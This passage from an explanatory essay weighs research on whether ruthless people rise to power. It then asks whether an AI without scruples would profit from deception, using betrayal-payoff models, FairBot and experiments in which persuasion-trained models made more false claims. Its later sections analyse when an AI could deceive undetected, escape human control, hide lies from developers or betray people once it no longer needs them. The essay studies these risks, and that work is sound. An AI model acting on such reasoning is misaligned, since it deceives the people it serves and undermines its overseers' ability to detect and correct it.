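People with the trait may run more often, as in the earlier example of the firm that picked its managers at random. Voters could then ignore the trait and still elect many people who have it. Nai's ratings of national candidates fit this pattern. Candidates were rated high in narcissism as a group, but those with higher ratings did not win more votes.

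The raters may also be responding to the job. Experts measure narcissism partly by rating whether a candidate wants attention from others, but anyone running a national campaign has to seek attention every day, even if they are shy and hate it. Historians comparing a president with people in general will also have read about his worst decisions, whereas friends or relatives rated the ordinary people in the comparison.

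A trait might also make results more extreme without improving them on average. Imagine 1,000 reckless candidates and 1,000 cautious ones. Both groups average 30% of the vote, but the reckless candidates' results vary more, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 8. If the results follow bell curves, the numbers at the extremes are as follows.

| Result | Reckless candidates | Cautious candidates |
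|---|---|---|
| More than 55% of the vote | 19 | 1 |
| Less than 5% of the vote | 19 | 1 |

Taking more risks would not help candidates on average, because it would produce as many humiliations as triumphs. But someone who studied only the 20 landslide winners would find that 19 of them were reckless, and might advise every candidate to take more risks. Narcissistic presidents had both higher ratings and more impeachment resolutions, which would fit a pattern of more extreme outcomes, both good and bad. However, most of the studies above compared averages, so they could not detect a difference in spread.

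Finally, people remember leaders who are both ruthless and successful. *The dark side of the mood* (Nai et al., 2023) names Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Jair Bolsonaro, Rodrigo Duterte and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as examples of politicians with dark traits, but adds that a general account of how such traits work in elections "remains elusive". All five led their countries. A councillor who bullied the local party and lost the nomination would not appear on such a list, and there may be many more people like that.

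## How far can these studies be trusted?

The research on ordinary careers is good enough to rule out a large general advantage for ruthless people in the middle ranks of organisations, but not a small one. It also provides little evidence about the very top, where researchers mostly depend on the opinions of people who have never met the leaders they are judging. Some errors in these studies make ruthlessness look more useful than it is, while others hide whatever use it has.

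### Who does the rating?

The scoping review by Smith and colleagues covered 40 studies. Four in five relied on outside raters, and 15 drew on just two collections of expert ratings, Nai's ratings of election candidates and the biographers' ratings of US presidents. A fault in either collection would therefore affect many papers that seem to confirm one another. Nearly half of the studies reported findings about Donald Trump. The review did not grade the quality of any of the 40.

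Raters' own politics may bias how they judge politicians. Nai and Maier (2021), in *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, compared how 200 scholars of US politics, 1,218 American citizens and 201 Dutch students rated Trump on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings from people on the left and on the right.

| Trait | Scholars (left, right) | US citizens (left, right) | Dutch students (left, right) |
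|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 6.95, 6.59 | 6.69, 5.68 | 6.69, 6.24 |
| Psychopathy | 6.77, 6.41 | 6.53, 4.42 | 6.13, 5.56 |
| Machiavellianism | 6.69, 6.30 | 6.57, 4.48 | 5.97, 5.80 |

American citizens on the left rated Trump about two points higher on psychopathy than those on the right did, while the gap among scholars was about 0.4 points. Nai and Maier conclude that experts are much less partisan than voters.

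That is probably true, but the comparison makes the experts look a little better than it should. Only 14 of the scholars were on the right. Nai and Maier report gaps of 0.34 to 0.69 standard deviations on the three dark traits, using a formula that assumes two groups of equal size. Using the actual group sizes, 14 and about 130, the gaps are roughly 0.6 to 1.2. Almost every scholar also placed Trump near the top of the scale, which left little room for their ratings to differ.

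A sharper criticism came from Wright and Tomlinson (2018), who found in *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* that an earlier group of experts rated Trump as less agreeable and less conscientious than even Clinton voters did. Nai and Maier reply that voters in such a divided country are a poor standard for comparison, and that the ratings of Dutch students, who can't vote in US elections, were closer to the experts' ratings. Experts and students also broadly agreed about Angela Merkel and two Dutch party leaders. However, agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, and the students may simply have followed the same kind of news coverage as the experts.

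The experts who rated the politicians placed themselves at 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), so their ratings probably make right-wing politicians look somewhat darker than they are. This bias would create a false link between dark traits and winning in years when the right does well, and hide a real link in years when it does badly. Researchers can adjust for the experts' politics, and PsyPost's *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred* reports that this adjustment did not change the findings on hostility between political camps.

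Liking a politician also distorts ratings. One reason is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of specific traits. De Vries and van Prooijen (2019) warn in *Voters rating politicians' personality* that voters also tend to assume that a politician they like resembles them in honesty-humility. An honest voter may therefore rate a dishonest favourite as honest.

### How well do experts agree?

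Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who follow American politics to rate Trump on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and seven did. Joly and Hofmans measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80, and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

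Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.71 for agreeableness, about 0.5 for extraversion, neuroticism and openness, and only 0.31 for conscientiousness. It is somewhat reassuring that agreement was highest for agreeableness, the trait closest to ruthlessness. But the low agreement on conscientiousness also matters, because Nai's estimate of how many votes psychopathy brings depends heavily on holding conscientiousness constant.

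Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the effect of their random disagreements, but not of the mistakes they share. A study of election results also needs experts to rank politicians in the same order, and seven people's ratings of one man cannot show whether they would.

In Lilienfeld and colleagues' study of US presidents, two experts' ratings of the same president correlated at 0.56 on average for boldness, but at only 0.31 for a cold and manipulative character. Both figures are normal for people rating someone else's personality. When raters disagree at random, a trait's measured correlation with performance is proportional to the square root of their agreement. So if the two traits helped presidents equally, boldness would look about a third more helpful (√(0.56/0.31) ≈ 1.34). That can't explain the whole difference between the traits, since coldness had no detectable link with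 historians' overall ratings.

Six presidents, including Zachary Taylor and Andrew Johnson, had only one rater. Leaving them out made the results for boldness slightly stronger.

### Judging character after the fact

Knowing the outcome can change how people remember or interpret behaviour. *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect in Ratings* (Martell, Guzzo and Willis, 1995) describes research in which people who knew that a group had performed well or badly relied on their own theories about groups and misjudged what the members had done.

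An experiment by Martinko, Randolph-Seng and colleagues (2018), in *An Examination of the Influence of Implicit Theories, Attribution Styles*, shows the same problem in ratings of leaders. All participants watched the same leader on video, but the researchers gave them different information about how well the leader and the followers had performed. This information, together with the participants' theories of leadership and their habits of explaining success and failure, accounted for about 10% of the variation in their ratings. A correlation of 0.32 would account for the same share, and most of the links between dark traits and leadership are much weaker.

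Lilienfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that assassination adds about as much to a president's greatness rating as five years in office. They think this is partly because a violent death improves a president's reputation and partly because presidents who attempt bold changes make enemies.

Hindsight probably leads raters to associate success with boldness more than with the dark traits. People tend to call a gamble "bold" if it succeeds and "reckless" if it fails, so outside raters may overlook ruthlessness in successful leaders and exaggerate it in disgraced ones. Smith and colleagues describe a study of 42 contemporary and historical leaders in which the 13 controversial ones had higher psychopathy scores than the 29 respected ones. The raters knew what these leaders had done, and that knowledge alone could have produced the difference.

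Lilienfeld and colleagues have some good replies. They asked what each president was like before he took office. They also found that bolder presidents had better relations with Congress, which few people would guess from the word "bold". And most of the links remained after they accounted for more obvious contributors to success, such as intelligence and the need for power. Still, a biographer who has spent years on Theodore Roosevelt's presidency can't easily forget it when describing him at 40.

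Colleagues see a politician's conduct first-hand, so their ratings avoid some of these problems. In a British study that Smith and colleagues summarise, 231 local politicians filled in a Machiavellianism questionnaire, and 178 of them also received performance appraisals. The more Machiavellian politicians said they did more political manoeuvring, but their appraisals were not significantly worse. With 178 people, though, the study would usually have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.15.

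### Is boldness part of psychopathy?

Whether psychopathy seems to help leaders depends partly on how psychologists define it. Miller and Lynam (2012), in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, pooled research on that inventory and questioned whether its boldness scores measure psychopathy at all. People who score high on boldness are not especially violent or antisocial, and they tend to be less neurotic than average, which is not a symptom of a disorder.

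Later research has strengthened this side of the argument. *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier* reports that boldness correlates at only 0.06 to 0.39 with other measures of psychopathy. *Psychopathic boldness* (Miller, Sleep and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 591 people, found that boldness and self-esteem had nearly identical links with other personality traits. Bold people also scored higher on the confident, outgoing part of narcissism, but not on its hostile part.

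Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*, defended boldness as part of psychopathy against Miller and Lynam. Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld (2014), in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath*, added that the classic descriptions of psychopaths, including Cleckley's, mention poise and an absence of anxiety. They argued that without boldness it would be hard to explain why business and romantic partners find psychopaths so appealing at first.

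They also suggest that very high boldness may turn into harmful recklessness, but admit that they lack evidence for this. Crowe, Weiss and colleagues (2020) examined that possibility in *Fearless Dominance/Boldness is not strongly related to externalizing behaviors* and found no strong link between boldness and aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour.

The more weight a questionnaire gives to boldness, the more useful psychopathy will seem to be for leaders. Suppose a total score gives equal weight to boldness and meanness, and the two are uncorrelated. If boldness correlates at 0.20 with becoming a leader and meanness at -0.10, the total correlates at (0.20 − 0.10)/√2 ≈ 0.07, which matches the pooled correlation between psychopathy and leadership emergence. A small positive correlation for the total is therefore compatible with meanness hurting a person's chances of becoming a leader, though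 the example doesn't prove that the pooled figure arose this way.

The content of a scale has changed results in other fields. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis, found a weaker link between the two when more of the psychopathy measure covered boldness.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the parts of psychopathy separately, which leaves a dispute mostly about terminology. Lilienfeld and colleagues themselves say that nobody should call a president psychopathic for boldness alone. Theodore Roosevelt, the boldest president, was only slightly above the presidents' average on impulsive antisociality. Whatever term psychologists choose, the success of bold people is not evidence that callousness helps.

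Joshua Miller, Colin Vize and other critics argue that questionnaires for Machiavellianism measure largely the same thing as those for psychopathy, although Machiavellians are supposed to be patient planners and psychopaths impulsive. If the questionnaires don't distinguish patient schemers from careless ones, studies that use them will understate how well the patient ones do. The long-term studies of disagreeableness don't settle this, because a patient schemer may be pleasant to work with.

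### Photographs, signatures and pronouns

Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so some researchers look for signs of narcissism in company documents. In a well-known 2007 study, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick used signs such as the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how much more the chief executive earned than the next-best-paid executive. Other researchers have measured the size of executives' signatures.

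These measures can be used to study people who would never answer a survey. Executives also have no reason to fake them, because they don't know that anyone will use a signature to assess their personality.

Some studies infer a chief executive's narcissism from their photograph, their signature or the gap between their pay and that of other executives, but it is unclear what these signs measure. The communications department may have chosen the photograph, and a large signature may be a habit from school. The pay gap causes the most trouble when studying who gains power, because a chief executive with strong influence over the board can obtain a higher salary without being vain. Treating high relative pay as a sign of narcissism therefore makes narcissists look powerful whether or not narcissism helped them gain power.

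Smith and colleagues give a similar warning about counting pronouns. They describe a study that compared first-person pronouns in speeches by four US presidents and five Australian prime ministers, and rated the presidents as more narcissistic. But a president heads the executive alone, while a prime minister speaks for a cabinet, so a president may be more inclined to say "I" whatever his personality.

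### What short questionnaires do to the results

Busy people will answer only a few questions. Nai's experts responded to two statements for each trait. Joly and Hofmans point out that on such short scales, one careless answer noticeably changes the score for that trait.

Random error usually makes effects look smaller. Suppose a short scale has a reliability of 0.40 and correlates at 0.05 with holding power. If the measure of power contains no error, the correlation with the trait itself is about

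0.05 / √0.40 ≈ 0.08.

The correction makes the effect larger, though still small, and increases the uncertainty by the same factor. In a sample of 457 people, the range of plausible values would widen from between -0.04 and 0.14 to between -0.07 and 0.22. A null result from a weak scale is therefore poor evidence that there is no effect. This is less of a problem for the American studies of graduates, because they used a longer questionnaire.

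Weak scales can also make a trait appear to have an effect when it has none, if researchers try to hold another trait constant but have measured it badly. In the pooled figures, extraversion correlated at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with emerging as a leader. If narcissism had no effect of its own, it would still correlate with emergence at about 0.18 (0.55 × 0.33), and controlling for extraversion would remove all of that correlation only if extraversion were measured perfectly.

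Now suppose the extraversion scale has a reliability of 0.40. Its correlations shrink to 0.35 and 0.21, and the formula used earlier gives narcissism an apparent effect of

(0.18 − 0.35 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.35²) ≈ 0.12.

If a study measures poorly how outgoing people are, narcissists can appear to emerge as leaders more often than equally outgoing people even when they don't. For this reason, studies that use only two or four questions to control for a trait deserve some suspicion.

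Short scales can be stable. *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)* (2024), by Jürgen Maier's group, again tested the six-statement scale from the German election surveys, using 106 candidates who had stood in both the 2021 Berlin state election and its 2023 rerun. Smith and colleagues describe the scale's reliability as high. This makes careless answers less of a concern, but politicians could still give the same flattering answers both times.

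### Does holding power change people?

To find out whether leading a team changes someone's personality, researchers can test the same people before and after a promotion.

Human Resources Online's *Taking on a leadership role helps people develop desirable traits* describes research led by Li Wen-dong at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His team used long-running American and Australian surveys to compare employees who became leaders with those who did not. The new leaders became more conscientious, but emotional stability had no significant relationship with leadership experience. According to Li, people expect a boss to be organised and dependable, and behaving this way for long enough becomes a habit.

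Psychopathic people tend to be low in conscientiousness, so this change would make leaders look less psychopathic than they were when they were promoted. Surveys of current leaders would then understate how much psychopathic traits had helped them rise.

The evidence from the Flemish graduates points in the other direction, because their antisocial tendencies were more closely related to managerial level after 15 years of work than before they started. A new manager might change in both ways, for example by keeping better records and also interrupting people more. But Li's research did not measure the dark traits, and the Flemish difference could be due to chance, so it is uncertain which change matters more.

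The pooled correlation between psychopathy and leadership emergence is 0.07. In a sample where half the people are leaders, that corresponds to a gap of 0.14 standard deviations between leaders and non-leaders. If becoming a leader raised psychopathy scores by even that small amount, it would produce the whole correlation, even if employers had ignored the trait.

### Who is missing?

Studies that leave out people who tried to become leaders and failed can miss the careers that ruthlessness ruined, as in the earlier example of the 30 chief executives. This omission can also distort studies of performance. If employers appoint ruthless candidates only if they are exceptionally able, the ruthless people appointed will perform well, and ruthlessness will seem to improve performance.

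People who refuse to take part are harder to allow for. Suppose 20% of the winners and 20% of the losers in a survey of election candidates are ruthless. Only 30% of the ruthless winners answer, because they now have a career to protect, while half of everyone else does.

| Group | Ruthless in reality | Ruthless among those who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 20% | 13% |
| Losers | 20% | 20% |

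Among the German state candidates surveyed, winners appeared less ruthless than losers, but fewer than half of those contacted gave usable answers. If ruthless winners were less likely to reply, the survey could show this gap even if voters had ignored the trait. There is no evidence that this happened, but it remains possible. The larger American study of graduates is more reliable on this point because its researchers could compare the people who replied with those who did not.

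Almost none of the most powerful people have taken part in these studies. Nai and Maier think national leaders such as Trump, Merkel or Vladimir Putin are unlikely ever to agree to a standard personality test. Researchers rely instead on experts, voters and speeches to learn about people at that level, with all the problems described above.

Research on politicians also concentrates on men in Western democracies. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that boldness could be a handicap for leaders in countries such as China, where people give more weight to the group's views. In a dictatorship, a politician who can have rivals arrested may gain far more from ruthlessness than one who needs votes, so studies of elections may understate how much ruthlessness can help a politician.

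Smith and colleagues did find psychological profiles of Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il, in which outside raters gave all three high scores for sadistic and narcissistic personality disorders. These profiles can't fill the gap, because the researchers chose notorious dictators and nobody gave the same test to the officials who competed with them and lost. The gap may be hard to close, since governments that restrict academic freedom are unlikely to welcome research on whether their leaders are psychopaths.

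### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would test people before their careers begin and then follow all of them, including those who drop out. It would measure boldness, callousness, impulsiveness and willingness to manipulate separately. Participants would answer questions about themselves, and people who know them would rate them too. The study would also record who applied for each position, who got it, how long they kept it and how well they did. To find out whether power changes people, researchers could test the participants again and compare those who narrowly won a promotion or an election with those who narrowly lost.

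Such a study would have to be enormous, because few people reach the top. If one person in 1,000 does, a study the size of the larger American one, with 457 people, would probably include no top leaders, while a study of 500,000 would include about 500. If callousness made no difference, the most callous tenth of the population would supply about 50 of those 500, give or take 13 by chance. If callousness raised that group's chances by half, it would supply about 71, which is a clear difference. In a study of 10,000 people, the group would supply about one leader in the first case and one or two in the second, a difference too small to detect.

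Some online personality tests have reached many people, but those people chose to take part, and many already had careers. Conscription records avoid both problems because few men could refuse the tests, and they took them before their careers began. For decades, Sweden and Finland examined most of their young men for military service, assessing personality as well as intelligence and health. In Sweden a psychologist interviewed the recruits, while Finland used a questionnaire. Both countries also keep population registers, which let researchers link the results to later income and occupation, and sometimes to company board membership and election results. The data also include the men who never reached executive or political office.

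These records come closer to the ideal than any survey of executives, but the armed forces collected them to find good soldiers and officers, not to measure callousness. Some recruits will have presented themselves as braver or more dutiful than they were, and others will have tried to fail. The records also contain few women. Both countries have little corruption by international standards, so ruthless people may find fewer opportunities there than elsewhere.

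## Would an AI without scruples have the advantage that ruthless people are said to have?

An AI system without scruples would do better than a scrupulous one if it could betray others unnoticed or no longer needed them. If others could tell that it had no scruples, it would lose partners, and that loss could easily exceed its gains from cheating. Both conclusions rest on arguments and simple models, because the findings about managers and politicians do not apply directly to AI.

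"Unconstrained AI" here means a system that pursues its goal with no reluctance to deceive, exploit or harm. The goal can be ordinary, such as winning contracts for a building firm.

### Traits that come together in people

In people, a lack of scruples often comes with impulsiveness, vanity or a lack of generosity. These traits can cancel out its benefits, as a lack of generosity did for the disagreeable American graduates. A correlation between ruthlessness and power therefore measures the effect of all these traits together, whereas an AI could be callous without being impulsive or vain.

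In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that human minds form a small cluster among all the minds that could exist. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. It doesn't cover temperament, but something similar probably holds there, since an AI need not share the brain and upbringing that make some people impulsive or vain.

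Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, expect more harm from people who are cold and manipulative but not impulsive than from people who are all three. Callous people with good self-control can hide what they are like, so they are seldom diagnosed or convicted. They may also be missing from much of the research.

The evidence on whether ruthless people get ahead is limited and mixed. The German survey of young employees suggests that they may, while the New Zealand survey suggests the opposite.

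### The argument from extra options

An unconstrained AI can do everything a scrupulous one can, including keeping promises, sharing credit and telling the truth, and it can also lie when lying works better. Its best option is therefore never worse than the scrupulous AI's. Suppose two otherwise identical systems each negotiate 100 contracts. In 95 of them honesty works best, so both are honest. In each of the other five, a lie would bring in an extra $10,000 and nobody would ever find out. Only the unconstrained system lies, and it finishes $50,000 ahead.

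Several writers on AI risk hold similar views, though their claims differ. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is the usual source for the idea that an AI could manipulate its way to power. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, he lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The AI could use it to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. A scrupulous AI could be just as skilled at persuasion, but an AI without scruples would also be willing to persuade people of things that are false.

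Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, to be ruthless unless researchers invent a way to prevent this. Very few possible actions would, for example, build a successful company from nothing, so an AI that manages it must have some way of finding them. One way is to search for whatever brings about the desired outcome, and such a search does not take harm into account unless someone finds out how to make it do so.

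Byrnes does not think that today's language models are ruthless by default. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. One reader objected that developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Enough of this training could make them ruthless too, by Byrnes's own account. His argument is about which systems will be ruthless, and he does not try to show that ruthless systems would outcompete decent ones.

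Althaus and Baumann mainly worry about malevolent people who gain power, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. They argue that anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a considerable disadvantage where politics is unstable and the rule of law is absent. They add that an AI might come to behave malevolently if doing so proved useful during training. By the same reasoning, training that rewarded cooperation could produce a trustworthy AI, and they recommend such training.

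### How extra options can hurt

The argument that an AI without scruples gains from having more options assumes that other people will treat it the same as an AI with scruples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from David Hume that shows what can happen when they don't. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but the first farmer will have no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. If the neighbour had known that the first farmer was unable to break a promise, he would have helped. The first farmer lost his harvest because he was free to cheat, even though he never did.

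In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) applied this idea to conscience. A blush can give away a lie, but people known to blush are easier to trust. Frank later extended the theory to other emotions. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so harms them.

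In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) compared two kinds of people: "straightforward maximizers", who always do what benefits them most, and "constrained maximizers", who give up some gains for the sake of a fair arrangement. He argued that constrained maximizers can expect to do better if there are enough of them and people can usually tell the two kinds apart.

A standard prisoner's dilemma shows how much each condition matters. Two suspects get two years each if both stay silent. Informing on the other takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Unconstrained suspects always inform. Constrained suspects stay silent only if they judge the other to be constrained, and their judgement is right with probability *a*. If a share *r* of all suspects are constrained, they serve less time on average than the others when

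*a* > (1 + *r*) / (1 + 2*r*).

| Share of suspects who are constrained | Accuracy they need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 68% |

When half the suspects are constrained and can judge with 90% accuracy whether another suspect is too, they serve 2.6 years on average and the others serve 2.9. At 60% accuracy, the constrained suspects serve 2.9 years and the others 2.6. So a conscience is an advantage only among people who are fairly good at recognising one in others.

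People do have some of this ability. Sparks et al. (2016) combined their own three experiments with earlier ones and found that people who have met briefly can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, even though each has a reason to deceive the other. But their accuracy could still be well below 75%. An AI that communicates in writing also gives no facial cues such as blushing, and a capable one could probably imitate whatever signs of sincerity people look for.

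People may also care how someone reaches a decision. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) models why we trust people who help without first working out what they would give up. People who help this way show that a large temptation would not sway them. An AI without scruples always has a reason to make that calculation, so its good deeds would be less reassuring to anyone who knew this.

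Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's theory may work only for a single newcomer among people who follow simple rules and do not choose their strategies rationally. The review *Emotions as strategic signals* treats Frank's theory as a version of Gauthier's and says that the underlying idea has met "devastating criticism". One basic difficulty is explaining why anyone should expect people to keep a promise once breaking it would benefit them more.

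That objection counts against the claim that keeping such a promise is rational, but not against the simpler point in Hume's example, that someone who really cannot break a promise will get offers that others do not. People can seldom prove that they are unable to break a promise, but a computer program might be able to.

### Could an AI prove that it will keep its word?

The philosopher Peter Danielson studied programs that can read each other's code before they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these do well against a wide range of opponents by cooperating only with programs that would cooperate in return. Some pairs never reach a decision, which can happen when each program is designed to predict the other's move and do the opposite.

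A later program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Its designers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. FairBot has no conscience, but it gets cooperation because its opponent can check how it decides.

The extra options open to an AI without scruples include constraining itself, which changes the argument that those options give it an advantage. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that it doesn't miss good deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) similarly argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities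 or better, might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating and making promises. But an AI that binds itself is not necessarily safer, because threats and blackmail, which the paper also mentions, work better when the victim believes that the blackmailer cannot back down.

People may be unable to take part in such deals. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how FairBot works but argues that humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to know how it will behave once it is much more capable. It compares such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest only with mechanics. Two advanced AI systems might be able to trust each other while cheating people. However, the supplement accepts that weaker systems may keep their promises, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people.

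### When does betrayal pay?

Most dealings, at work or elsewhere, are repeated. According to Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), cooperation between partners who meet repeatedly requires that future exchanges be worth more than the gain from cheating now. Adding the chance of getting away with cheating gives a simple model.

Suppose an agent can cheat a partner for a gain of *g*. With probability *p* the partner finds out and ends the relationship, which would have been worth *V* in every later round. The agent gives each round a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to the round before. The lost future is then worth *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* and so on, which adds up to *dV*/(1 − *d*). Betrayal pays if

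*g* > *p* × *dV* / (1 − *d*).

The table uses a gain of 10 and a value of 1 for each later round.

| Weight on the future (*d*) | Value of the lost future | Betrayal pays if the chance of being caught is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | anything, even 100% |
| 0.95 | 19 | below 53% |
| 0.99 | 99 | below 10% |
| 0.999 | 999 | below 1% |

None of these agents has scruples, but they behave very differently. The one in the top row acts like an impulsive psychopath and cheats even when it is certain to be caught, while the one with a weight of 0.99 cheats only when the risk of being caught is low. An unconstrained AI without human impulsiveness might therefore betray people less often than a psychopath and gain more from it. If so, the poor job performance of psychopathic employees is weak evidence of how well such an AI would do.

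The condition stays the same if a similar chance to cheat comes up in every round and the agent has to choose between always cheating and never cheating. But an agent with a 10% chance of being caught each time it cheats has a 65% chance of being caught at least once in ten rounds.

The agent also has to estimate the risk correctly. Suppose *d* is 0.95 and the agent puts the chance of being caught at 30% when it is really 70%. It expects to come out 4.3 ahead, but on average it ends up 3.3 behind. A scrupulous agent never makes this mistake because it doesn't consider cheating. Anyone who is bad at judging such risks may do better with a firm rule against betrayal, even though the rule excludes some real opportunities.

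The formula also leaves out potential partners who avoid the agent from the start. With *d* at 0.95, an honest relationship is worth 20, including the current round. One betrayal with a 30% risk raises that to 24.3. If a reputation for being willing to betray drove away more than about 18% of the agent's potential partners, it would do worse overall than an honest agent.

### How an AI differs from a human schemer

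A human schemer has only one career to lose, but an AI may run as many copies. Suppose 100 copies each deal with a different partner, and all the partners leave if any copy is caught. Getting caught then loses 100 times as much future benefit, so with *d* at 0.95, betrayal by one copy is worthwhile only if the risk of being caught is below about 0.5%, instead of 53%. This assumes that the copies share a goal and that the partners know they are dealing with the same system. A developer could weaken the effect by releasing the system under a new name.

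A shared reputation also gives the copies a reason to cheat together. If all 100 cheat at once, and a single event such as a leaked file decides whether anyone finds out, the gain is also 100 times as large and the threshold returns to 53%. A shared reputation would therefore discourage small, scattered betrayals much more than a coordinated one.

Developers can inspect an AI far more closely than an employer can inspect a manager. They can put it through thousands of invented situations and record everything it writes, which makes an unscrupulous AI more likely to be caught. If caught, it may also lose more than a partner, because developers can retrain it to have different goals. Bostrom argues that most agents would have reason to avoid this, since an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones.

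But inspection can also teach an AI to hide its lies. Byrnes warns that a system trained to treat lying as bad may learn only that getting caught is bad. If developers punish only the lies they detect, they may make the next one harder to catch.

An AI does not age and might value a result in 50 years as much as one tomorrow, and this patience could make it more honest. However, the weight *d* also depends on whether the relationship will continue. If there is a 10% chance before each round that developers will replace the system, *d* cannot be higher than 0.90, however patient the AI is. In the example above, it would then cheat even if it were sure to be caught. An AI that expected its successors to share its goal and inherit its reputation would have more to lose from being caught.

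The biggest difference may be whether the AI still needs people. If each later round with a human partner is worth only 0.1 instead of 1, the lost future is worth 1.9 when *d* is 0.95 and 9.9 when it is 0.99. In both cases, betraying the partner for a gain of 10 is worthwhile even if discovery is certain. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate pi and treats people well because that helps. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement compares this to European powers breaking treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

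Human rulers rarely stop needing other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and farmers, and has to keep enough of them loyal. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might not need anyone. If several AI systems had similar power, they might still need one another's trust, but that would protect people only if the systems judged each other partly by how they treated humans.

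While an AI without scruples still needed others, honesty might usually be its best policy. It would then behave much like a scrupulous AI, so even ten years of fair dealing would be weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed anyone.

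## Do AI agents that deceive and exploit do better in experiments?

Lying helps AI agents in some individual deals, but experiments have not shown that it makes them more successful overall. In the best-known business simulation, the model with the highest profit in September 2026 never lied, and several models that lied and cheated finished well behind it. Training models to win over an audience usually makes them more deceptive, though most of their gains seem to come from something other than deception.

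The calculations in the previous section imply that betrayal benefits the betrayer mainly when nobody notices or can respond. If so, liars will do better in experiments where their victims cannot remember the betrayal, warn others or walk away.

### Winning sales and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each message from a real text, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. An OpenAI model then played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

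After training, each model competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, and another OpenAI model checked the messages for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that training had not made more persuasive would win 50% of the contests.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
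|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model wrote that the case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric in the election statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models' social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

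The paper's summary pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For example, it lists a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that sales increase, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The figures for deceptive marketing are also relative increases in a rare behavior. The 14.0% rise was from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches.

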